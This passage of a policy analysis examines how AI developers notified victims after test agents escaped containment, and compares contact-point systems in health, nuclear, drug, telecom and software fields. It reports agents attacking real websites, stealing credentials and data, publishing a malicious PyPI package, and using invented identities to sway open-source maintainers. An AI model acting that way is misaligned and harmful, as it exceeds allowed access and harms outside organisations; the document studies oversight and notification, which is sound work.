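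The table compares these incidents with the others. "Not established" means the accounts cited here don't include the date, although the company may have given it elsewhere.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Affected party notified | Publication | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, but it had detected the attack itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
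| Anthropic, three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, a real website in an outside firm's test | Not established | By 4 August | Not established | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta, one undisclosed company | Not established | Not established | Not established | 3–9 August | Not established |
| Google, outside systems | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

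Anthropic sent notices much sooner after finding its incidents than OpenAI did in the Medicare case, but it was no quicker to find them. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to send notices, while OpenAI took at least 29. If the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened on the last day of April, it was 88 days old when Anthropic sent its notices, compared with 83 days for the Medicare incident.

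The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so the delay before discovery mattered to them. After three months, some of the logs they needed to check Anthropic's account may have been gone. In the most serious case, the model had obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a working database.

The number of affected organisations depends on how one counts. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic notified PyPI and counted the security company whose credentials the package stole as affected. Anthropic didn't say in its post whether it tried to trace the owners of the other 14 systems.

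Less is known about Meta's case. Meta disclosed it in the week before 10 August and attributed it to a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this. Without dates for the Google incident that the *New York Times* reported, nobody can judge how promptly Google acted.

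In most of these cases the developer knew before the victim did, so it could decide when the victim would find out and, if the victim never noticed, whether anyone would. Hugging Face is the exception because it detected the attack on its own, which is probably one reason the public heard about it within days.

### One contractor, several clients

Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the tests behind Anthropic's three incidents, Meta's incident and one of OpenAI's. Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic says that it and Irregular misunderstood each other about the setup, so machines that should have been isolated had live internet access.

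Such a mistake may create several duties to notify others. The contractor's client needs to know what its model did, and other clients need to know that their tests may have the same fault. The organisation that the model attacked needs to know most urgently, but it has no contract with either company and may never have heard of the contractor. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they assigned any of these duties.

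Anthropic notified both Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. According to CyberScoop, Irregular had reported an incident to OpenAI by 4 August. Meta made its disclosure the same week, and an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem that Anthropic had described. This order of events is consistent with Anthropic warning the contractor, which then warned its other clients. But Anthropic named Irregular in its public post on 30 July, so OpenAI and Meta could equally have read the post and asked. The accounts don't show whether Irregular contacted all its clients, and on 7 August it would not say whether other AI companies were affected, according to *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026).

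In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. OpenAI gave an almost identical explanation for its own incident at Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the two developers used the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same website. Its owner might then receive two notices about what looks like one intrusion, or none if each developer assumes that the other has sent one. Only Irregular would be able to spot the overlap.

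A contractor can warn its other clients without revealing much. Suppose Larch, the fictional AI company, tells its testing firm that an exercise had live internet access. The firm could write to all its clients the same day: "Some of our test machines could reach the internet between 1 April and 23 July. Please check your transcripts." This message doesn't identify Larch, its model or its victim. The contract should require the firm to send such a warning and should say who notifies any affected outside organisation. Larch should probably do this, because it has the model's transcripts and can explain what the model was trying to do. But if Larch hasn't confirmed within a day that it has notified the organisation, the testing firm should do so itself.

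The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, found 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to influence people who maintain open-source software. The institute said the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. Like Irregular, it reported incidents involving OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which then published a short account of both testers' cases. OpenAI (2026) called for collaboration across the industry and with outside evaluators. This collaboration would be easier if the developer and the tester agreed before each test who would contact any real person an agent approached.

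### Standing arrangements between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share with one another three kinds of information about advanced AI: vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

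An agent that escapes its test environment seems to fit all three categories. Under this agreement, OpenAI could have told Anthropic and Google in early July that its agents were attacking Artifactory and communicating through it. But the Forum would have been little use to Hugging Face or Irregular, since neither was a member when the companies signed. The agreement helps developers learn from each other's incidents, while affected parties have to rely on direct notice.

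There is some evidence that members use the Forum. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it about Chinese competitors who copied their models by collecting the models' answers. All three companies benefit from sharing this information, and none has to admit a mistake. A company has much less incentive to report its own runaway agent. When Anthropic explained why it began its review in July, it mentioned OpenAI's public post but no private warning, which suggests that the post did more to alert Anthropic than any private warning did.

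CISA's AI playbook can help a warning reach more companies, because the agency can pass on a voluntary report without naming the sender. If Hugging Face had sent CISA its evidence, including the server's name, and CISA had circulated the details within a day or two, OpenAI might have recognised the server at once. The playbook does not require anyone to warn an affected party.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which an industry pools warnings. It was meant to serve operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, so hospitals and water companies could have received warnings too. The instruction alone doesn't show that the centre is operating. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, began a smaller scheme in October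 2024. Anyone can submit an AI incident to it, and participating organisations receive anonymised data. Anonymity encourages submissions, but the data then lacks the kind of detail that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face.

### Competition law, confidentiality and liability

Competition law restricts what AI companies, as competitors, may tell each other. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was limiting what the three companies shared about copying. The legal risk depends on what they share. If Anthropic tells Meta that a contractor's machines have live internet access, customers lose nothing. But if it adds that the model involved won't be ready until spring, Meta can use that to plan its own release.

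In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from federal antitrust law and protected companies from lawsuits over it. The act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it, but the latest renewal known at the time of writing lasts only until 30 September 2026, so companies will need to check whether it is in force. Like CISA's playbook, the act might not cover misbehaviour that doesn't breach anyone's security. In Europe, NIS2 encourages organisations to exchange threat information but doesn't exempt them from competition law.

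None of this gives companies much reason to delay telling an affected party, which is usually not a competitor. For example, a company can tell a hospital that a model got into its server without mentioning release dates.

Confidentiality, too, may justify delaying publication but not delaying a private notice. Anthropic said it could not yet release most of its transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations, but it had already notified the two it could reach. A contractor's promise to keep a client's secrets is more of an obstacle, because the contractor may know about a victim whom the client doesn't want to contact. The contract can make an exception for such cases, which is much easier to negotiate before an incident than after.

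Liability is probably the strongest deterrent to notifying. A notice gives the recipient evidence for a lawsuit, and without it the recipient may not know there is anyone to sue. The 2015 act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing threat information, but not from lawsuits over the break-in itself. Lawyers can reduce the risk by limiting the first notice to what the model accessed, when it did so and which passwords to change, without discussing fault. Early notice also lets the recipient limit the damage, which may reduce any compensation the company later owes.

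These arguments are convincing when the victim would probably find out anyway, as Hugging Face did. They are weaker when the victim has noticed nothing, because staying silent may then benefit the company, as it could have in the Medicare case. A legal duty to notify affected parties would help, and so would some protection for companies that notify early, provided that protection didn't leave the victims to pay for the damage.

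## Have single points of contact worked in other fields?

AI companies' arrangements for warning each other are too new to show whether a designated contact gets bad news to the right person sooner, but health ministries, nuclear regulators, drug companies and emergency services have used them for decades. It is easy to count the organisations that have named a contact, harder to check whether anyone answers, and hardest to find out whether having a contact makes reports faster or more accurate.

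### National Focal Points for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require each country to have a *National Focal Point*, an office that exchanges urgent messages with the World Health Organization (WHO). If an event might become an international health emergency, the country must notify WHO through this office within 24 hours of assessing it. Officials use an annex to the regulations to decide which events qualify. The focal point must also pass WHO's messages to the rest of the government and gather information from other ministries.

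The International Health Regulations call for a centre rather than a person, so a country should stay reachable when one official is away. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* says the office must be available at all times and keep its contact details up to date, and should ideally have a generic institutional email address. But each government decides where to put the office and how much it may decide alone. As a result, focal points vary in their qualifications, location and power to make decisions, according to *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012).

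All but one government had established a focal point by 2012, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012). But having a focal point doesn't guarantee that it can be reached. *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context*, a study of South Sudan, describes one with too few staff and no official email address or telephone line. The country still notified WHO of yellow fever and measles outbreaks in 2019, so its officials must have found another way to report them.

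*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how focal points see their own work. The researchers invited all 196 focal points to complete an online survey in October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and 121 responded. Almost all respondents knew whom to contact at WHO, and 96 per cent said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO.

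The focal points' difficulties were mostly with their own governments. Only 55 per cent thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to involve the focal point. Nearly 10 per cent lacked access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. More than 35 per cent had to get clearance from officials elsewhere in government before notifying WHO. Over 10 per cent had no system for staying reachable at all times, even though the regulations require it.

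These problems probably delayed reports to WHO. When asked how quickly they usually notified WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable, 69 per cent of respondents said 24 to 48 hours and 28 per cent said 48 to 72 hours. Unless the first answer also covered faster reporting, most focal points were missing the 24-hour deadline by their own account.

Respondents also had reasons to hesitate. Asked what affected the timing of their notifications, 53 per cent cited concern about how WHO would use the information, 41 per cent their own lack of authority and 33 per cent possible damage to tourism or trade. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Worry about lawsuits and losing customers could make an AI company hesitate in the same way.

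Packer and colleagues relied on self-reports from focal points, and 75 didn't respond. The researchers also couldn't compare countries with and without a focal point, because nearly every country has one. Their survey shows what obstacles focal points face, but not how much faster WHO hears about outbreaks because focal points exist.

WHO's Western Pacific office tests the region's focal points in an annual exercise called Crystal. It contacts them with an invented emergency and records their responses. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analyses the 16 exercises held between 2008 and 2024.

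| Share of participants | Average, 2008–2024 | 2022, influenza | 2023, radiological event | 2024, insect-borne virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable by email | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachable by telephone | 64% | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Notified WHO of the event | 80% | 96% | 91% | 57% |
| Contacted another sector or agency | 73% | 88% | 52% | 66% |

The telephone results are poor for offices that are supposed to be available around the clock. They may even overstate how many focal points can be reached, because the percentages leave out countries that didn't take part, about a fifth of those invited in an average year. The exercise also counted focal points as reachable if they answered at an alternative address or number they had provided, so an outsider with only the registered details might have reached fewer of them.

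Goddard and colleagues conclude that notification has improved over time, and the exercises up to 2023 support this. But in the 2024 exercise, only 20 of 35 participants notified WHO of the fictional outbreak. Contact with other sectors was weakest in the radiological exercise, perhaps because most focal points are in health ministries and know fewer people who deal with radiation. An AI agent's intrusion into a hospital would also involve more than one government department.

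The regulations also allow WHO to use sources other than focal points and then ask a country to verify what it has heard. According to WHO's timeline, its China office learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received some on 3 January. China's focal point therefore didn't give WHO its first warning of COVID-19, but WHO did have an official counterpart to question.

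In January 2021 a committee reviewing the regulations said that focal points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification". Governments amended the regulations in 2024 and left the focal points' functions unchanged, but each country must now also designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. The authority and the focal point may be the same office. Goddard and colleagues warn that if they are separate, governments will have to be clear about which does what so that people don't confuse them.

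### Contact points for nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention applies to accidents that could send a significant amount of radioactive material into another country. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and say what happened, when and where. Further details, such as the weather and the likely course of the release, can follow as they become available. Each country must tell the IAEA and the other parties which office sends and receives these messages, and that office must be available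 at all times. The IAEA has its own focal point and must pass what it receives to other countries that the accident may affect.

This design is good for an emergency because officials can send the first message before they know the cause, and a country that can't reach a neighbour can go through the IAEA. The convention also doesn't rely on a list of telephone numbers staying correct.

The IAEA tests the system with exercises called ConvEx, held at three levels of difficulty. The simplest check whether contact points receive a message and respond. More demanding ones give officials a task, such as completing a notification form or requesting help. The largest, usually held every three to five years, simulate a whole emergency. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in one based on an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. The high turnout shows that governments take the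 exercises seriously, but an office will probably answer faster when it is expecting a drill.

In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA reported difficulty communicating with Japan's official contact point in the early phase of the March 2011 accident. Communication improved after the agency's director general visited Japan and the agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo. Japan had a designated contact point and a treaty obligation, and there was no doubt that an accident had happened. But its officials were dealing with an earthquake, a tsunami and several damaged reactors at once, and IAEA staff in Japan could get answers that they could not get by sending messages from Vienna.

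A country can also stay silent even when its contact point works. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex. Russia denied responsibility. The concentrations over most of Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the convention may not have required anyone to report the release.

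### The qualified person in a drug company

The contacts for outbreaks and nuclear accidents represent governments. The closest equivalent inside a private company is probably the European Union's *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale. Every company that holds an EU licence for a medicine must have such a person available at all times. The person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give them enough authority to influence its safety work.

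The European Medicines Agency's guidance makes a company's qualified person the single contact for regulators on drug safety, 24 hours a day. It also expects them to know about emerging safety concerns and any safety commitments the company made to get its licence. The company has to document who takes over when the qualified person is away. National regulators can ask for a local contact as well, but that contact reports to the qualified person. This works well for companies with many local offices, because an official in Lisbon can speak to someone nearby while the qualified person remains the authoritative source.

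The reporting rules also prevent a company from gaining time by withholding information from its contact. A company has 15 days to report a suspected serious side effect to the EU's database. The 15 days start when any of its staff or contractors, including a sales representative, learns that there is an identifiable patient, an identifiable source for the report, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The database sends an automatic acknowledgement, so the company can tell whether its report arrived.

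Even so, the qualified person can only report what the rest of the company passes on. In 2012, British inspectors at the Swiss drug company Roche found about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had checked for possible side effects. According to the European Medicines Agency, 15,161 of them were about patients who had died, although it was not known whether the medicines had contributed. The agency later concluded that the failures did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines involved.

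Staff running a patient support programme may not have thought of themselves as collecting safety data. An AI company could make the same mistake if its researchers treated logs of an agent's behaviour as experimental results, as OpenAI seems to have done with the wiki incident. A designated contact would not have found Roche's reports just by waiting for people to call. Somebody had to check what other departments were collecting, and an outside inspector did.

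Inspections are a good way to find this kind of failure but a poor way to measure how much the post helps. Every company must have a qualified person, so there are no companies without one for comparison. British inspectors also choose whom to visit partly based on risk, so a tally of their findings would make the industry look worse than it is.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

Drug companies usually have days to make a report, but a telephone company that can't connect emergency calls needs to tell people within minutes. At about 12.30am on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, began upgrading a firewall. For about 14 hours, many of its customers in four parts of the country couldn't reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number. According to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*,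 the outage may have affected 605 calls, 455 of which appear not to have connected, and Optus linked it to two deaths. Coroners are still investigating.

Optus had to notify several bodies, including the communications department and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). At 2.45pm an associate director of government affairs emailed the department, saying they had "just been informed" of the problem and had no further details. At 2.52pm Optus wrote again to say services had returned to normal and 10 calls might have been affected (Optus, 2025).

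Both emails went to an address that the department no longer used. An official testified that the department had created a new address on 27 August and told phone companies on 11 September to switch, according to iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage*. Optus replied the next day that it had updated its systems, and it sent 272 other notices to the correct address.

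The 272 routine notices seem to have come from an automated system. Optus had probably updated the address in that system but not for the person who handled exceptional messages and wrote the two emails about Triple Zero. When the department pointed out the mistake on 22 September, the sender promised to "add this email to our database".

Nobody was monitoring the old mailbox. SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator, asked why it hadn't at least sent an automatic reply. The department learned of the outage when ACMA telephoned at 3.30pm on Friday, nearly 25 hours after the first email. Officials then searched their records and found both messages. In the Medicare case a year later, OpenAI's email to a working Australian inbox went unread for 35 and a half hours, so a valid address is only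 part of the solution.

Optus had also copied in someone from the communications minister's office, who didn't tell the department. A no-wrong-door rule would have required that person to forward the email. Without one, it is understandable that nobody did, because phone companies often report minor outages and this one appeared to have affected 10 calls and ended.

### A correct address for a wrong number

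Understating the number of affected calls was more serious than misdirecting the email. The true number was about 60 times the one in the notice. Even if the email had reached the right mailbox, an official would have read that Optus had fixed a small problem and was checking on the callers. The department might have asked questions, but it would have had no obvious reason to alert a minister urgently.

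The outage was also over, or nearly over, by the time Optus wrote, so even a perfect notice at 2.45pm couldn't have connected a call from that morning. It could have prompted earlier checks on people who had failed to get through, if it had identified all of them. Four days later, Optus found another seven failed calls and had not yet checked on those callers, according to a situation report by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, which also handles communications.

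The warnings that could have shortened the outage came from outside the company. Optus found that its call centre staff had not escalated five calls they received during the outage about problems with Triple Zero. James Chisholm, the department's deputy secretary for communications, said in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that the telecommunications ombudsman had also told Optus that emergency calls weren't working. Optus therefore had a problem with incoming messages as well as outgoing ones. Its government affairs contact sent an email within minutes of hearing about the outage, but this was hours after a customer had told the company.

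Kerry Schott's independent review for Optus found at least 10 mistakes in the upgrade (RNZ, 2025) and a workplace culture that slowed the response to crises (Newell, *Optus triple-0 failure*). A better point of contact would not have corrected either problem.

The case also shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a notification has happened. In his opening statement to a Senate committee, Chisholm said that Optus had "notified" the department at 2.45pm on the Thursday, but he didn't mention the wrong address. After the mistake came out at the same hearing, he argued that notification happens only when the right recipient gets the message. The Australian Parliament's *Tabled documents* (2025) lists a revised version of his statement from the same day. His second position makes sense as a legal test, since a company shouldn't be able to comply by writing to an address that nobody checks.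 But a department that retires an address without forwarding its mail also bears some responsibility.

Chisholm called the question of the inbox "totally irrelevant" to the failure of the emergency service, according to SBS's *Communications minister accused of misleading parliament over Optus notification*. The regulator's lawsuit is consistent with that view. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus committed 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. ACMA's announcement mentions no breach of the notification rules. If Optus faces no other penalties, other companies will learn that they may not be fined for sending the government a misleading notice.

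Drills don't necessarily catch such mistakes. Before the outage, the minister had asked the department to prepare a simulation of one, and Chisholm told the committee that this had left officials better prepared, according to the Australian Senate's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2025). It is unclear whether the simulation involved a phone company sending a notice, and if it took place before the address changed, it couldn't have revealed this fault. Whoever changes an address should send a test message to it and ask the people who might need to write to it to do the same.

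The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) explains that by February 2026 the department was logging every notice and escalating incidents according to their scale. It had also given mobile networks separate instructions for reporting problems with Triple Zero, so that these would stand out from ordinary outages. These changes are sensible, but officials still depend on the company to report the scale of an incident correctly. The Senate inquiry proposed a more radical reform, replacing the phone company Telstra with a new public body to answer emergency calls. It also wanted a review of the "fragmented" procedures for checking on people whose calls fail, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*.

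### Liaison and information officers in an emergency

Firefighters in California developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after agencies fighting the same fires had trouble working together. American emergency services now use it for most kinds of disaster. One incident commander has overall control and appoints a *liaison officer* to deal with other organisations and a *public information officer* to deal with the public and the press. Both report directly to the commander, so they can get facts and approvals without going through several departments. They can have assistants in a long emergency.

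Other organisations send representatives to the liaison officer, and these representatives are expected to have authority to speak for their organisations. This avoids a common problem with contact points, where two people speak promptly but then both have to ask for permission.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre, 2006) examined how the system worked in nine disasters. It concluded that the system works best when the people using it already belong to a community and are familiar with the tasks. The study assessed the system as a whole, so its results can't isolate the effect of either officer. Still, they suggest that naming an AI company employee as liaison officer on the day of an incident won't achieve much if the agencies involved have never met that person.

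An information officer can also spread a wrong figure quickly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, officials said for about a month that the well was leaking around 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that the leak had begun at about 62,000 barrels a day. The joint information system kept agencies consistent with one another, so they all gave the wrong figure. As with the 10 calls at Optus, someone needed to check the number before everyone repeated it.

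### Coordinators for software flaws

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has been passing reports of software flaws to the companies responsible since 1988. It can't order a company to fix anything, but it can publish the flaw, which is its main leverage. Under its normal policy, it does so 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, even if the company hasn't replied or there is no fix.

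People want a contact to bring quicker responses, and CERT/CC is also one of the few whose effect on speed researchers have tried to measure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies fixed flaws that became public through CERT/CC and through another source. Companies responded faster to the flaws that came through CERT/CC. Publication itself made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. The comparison doesn't prove that CERT/CC's coordination caused the faster fixes, because CERT/CC may have handled different kinds of flaws or attracted more attention from companies.

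A large experiment, however, suggests that going through a central contact works less well than writing to organisations directly. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations that their systems had security problems. They wrote to some directly, using contacts from public records of who runs each part of the internet, and tried to reach others through national computer emergency teams or the American one. They tracked who fixed the problem over several weeks and compared the results with a group that received no notice. Direct, detailed messages worked best, but even then most recipients did nothing, and repeated messages didn't help.

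The two findings are compatible because the studies looked at different problems. Arora and colleagues studied flaws in products, where one company has to write a fix that many customers need. Li and colleagues studied problems on particular machines, which only the owner could fix, so an intermediary mostly added a step. An AI agent's break-in could involve either kind of problem. If an agent has entered one museum's server through a weak password, the developer should write to the museum. If it has found a flaw in software that thousands of museums use, a coordinator can find the software company, agree on a date to publish the flaw, and warn the other museums at the same time.

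Website owners can publish a small file called security.txt, which says where to report a security flaw. The technical standard for it, RFC 9116, requires an expiry date and recommends one less than a year away. The date doesn't prove that anyone reads the mailbox, but it lets a sender see when the contact details are out of date, which Optus's employee had nothing to indicate.

### What carries over to AI

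The contacts in these fields did best when they could get facts from colleagues who didn't report to them. Focal points without that power waited for clearance, Roche's qualified person didn't receive the unassessed reports, and Optus's government affairs employee passed on a number that was badly wrong. Appointing a deputy and maintaining a working address are much easier than giving a contact that power. New York and Illinois will require large AI developers to name a contact and substitutes, but won't require developers to give them access to incident files.

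Acknowledging messages looks like the easiest improvement. If Optus's employee had expected a reply within 15 minutes, they would have had a reason to phone when none came. An automatic reply isn't enough for an urgent warning, because it shows only that a machine received the message, and both sides need to know that a person has read it.

In older fields, outsiders can often notice an incident, such as an outbreak, a radiation leak or a failed emergency call, and ask the designated contact about it. This is harder with AI incidents.

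| Event | Who else might notice? | What can they do if the contact stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Doctors, journalists, other countries | WHO can ask the country to verify reports |
| Nuclear accident | Neighbours with radiation monitors | Ask through the IAEA, and publish their measurements |
| Harm from a medicine | Patients and doctors | Report it to the regulator themselves |
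| Failed emergency calls | Callers, police, the ombudsman | Alert the company or the regulator |
| Software flaw | Other researchers | Ask CERT/CC to coordinate and publish |
| AI agent's intrusion | The affected party, if it checks its logs | Investigate, perhaps without knowing whose agent it was |

If only the developer knows of an intrusion, as in the Medicare case, officials won't know to call the developer's contact, even if that person would answer within a minute. Regular inspections, like those in the drug industry, could partly make up for this.

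Drug regulators also have more power than most AI authorities. A company needs a licence to sell a medicine in the EU and can lose it if its safety monitoring is bad enough. The drug industry has also used its definitions of a serious side effect for decades, while an AI company's contact often has little precedent for classifying an incident and can misclassify one in good faith.

Finally, a national focal point has one main counterpart, WHO, which can run an exercise for a whole region and see who answers. An AI company may have to reach a cyber agency in one country, a regulator in another and a hospital in a third, and nobody is responsible for testing all those contacts. The company could test some of them itself by sending each authority a short message every few months and telephoning those that don't reply. It can't do this with every organisation its agents might break into, so it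 will also need someone who can find contact details for affected parties when an incident happens.

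## Should everything go through one channel?

A company can name a contact, appoint a deputy and test the telephone number without deciding how much of its communication should go through that contact. It could forbid everyone else to discuss an incident with outsiders, or treat the contact as one of several people who talk to them.

A single channel is meant to keep the facts consistent, leave one record, make somebody clearly responsible and stop the company from forgetting a recipient. Most of the benefit comes from one person knowing about every message, even if other people send some of them.

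### Consistent facts

If one coordinator at Larch, the fictional AI company, clears every message about an intrusion, the regulator's form and the company's blog will give the same date. An official who receives two different dates has to find out which is right before doing anything else. But a coordinator can't guarantee that the information is correct. Optus gave the Australian government a single figure for its failed emergency calls, and it was far too low.

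Second sources can catch errors in a single reporting channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and cites a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent.

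A message can also lose detail when it passes through people who don't need that detail. In the email to Services Australia, OpenAI's security team explained that a model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface", as Information Age reports. That is enough for a security engineer to start looking for the flaw. Two weeks later OpenAI told journalists that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This statement was accurate and suited its audience, but it lacked the detail needed to repair the server.

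Lawyers or press staff running the channel will tend to cut the first kind of sentence, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid helping other attackers. Engineers may leave out what a minister's office needs to understand that the matter is serious, as the security team did in September.

### One record

The case for one record is stronger than the case for one channel. Without a single record, Larch may not notice that it has written to the regulator but not to the hospital. But someone has to decide what counts as one entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among its unsolved questions when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. For example, OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. A single log entry for Australia would show a notice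 on 10 September and look complete, while separate entries for each website would show whether the other owners had been told.

Recording an incident doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, which draws on the national auditor's findings. In September 2023, an internal audit recommended a central register of suspected breaches. The agency marked the recommendation as closed the next month, but the national auditor has not verified that the agency carried it out.

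A shared log doesn't require a single spokesperson. An engineer can write directly to another engineer and copy the message into the log.

### Clear responsibility

With a single coordinator, a minister knows whom to call and a board knows whom to question about a late notice. But people who are accountable for every statement tend to wait until they are certain, as OpenAI says it did over the Medicare intrusion. A coordinator whom executives blame for mistakes but not for silence would probably wait too. The coordinator therefore has to have a deadline, and executives have to tolerate first messages that turn out to be partly wrong.

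Governments have a different problem, because they want to use reports both to learn from failures and to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, since the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. The FAA dealt with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting scheme, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator tried the same arrangement, only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part, so having a non-regulator collect the reports isn't enough if the industry sees no point in taking part.

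Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. A government that wants both kinds of report probably needs two channels.

### Missed recipients

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single channel that serves many agencies. Its staff send reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency, among others, and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. This is convenient for the sender, and it presumably works because the staff know in advance which agency handles which kind of accident. An AI agent might get into the systems of a museum, a hospital or a foreign health ministry, so no list of agencies would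 cover every AI incident.

CSET has instead called for a federated framework, in which government, industry and nonprofits would use one reporting standard but keep separate systems. It blames the lack of such a framework for fragmented and inconsistent reporting in healthcare. A federated system keeps working if any one office fails, but the sender still has to find the right office. Even a good national channel wouldn't solve the problem across borders. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, but those reports wouldn't by themselves reach the Australian government.

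A single channel makes least sense for incoming messages. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. If they all had to find the same mailbox, companies would presumably hear from fewer of them.

A deputy and a second mailbox help if the reporting channel breaks down, but they don't stop managers from keeping quiet. OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software, only after outsiders had made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. If the only people allowed to report an incident are those it embarrasses, their colleagues need a lawful way to report it without them.

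### Protected side channels

California's SB 53 gives such a route to AI company employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

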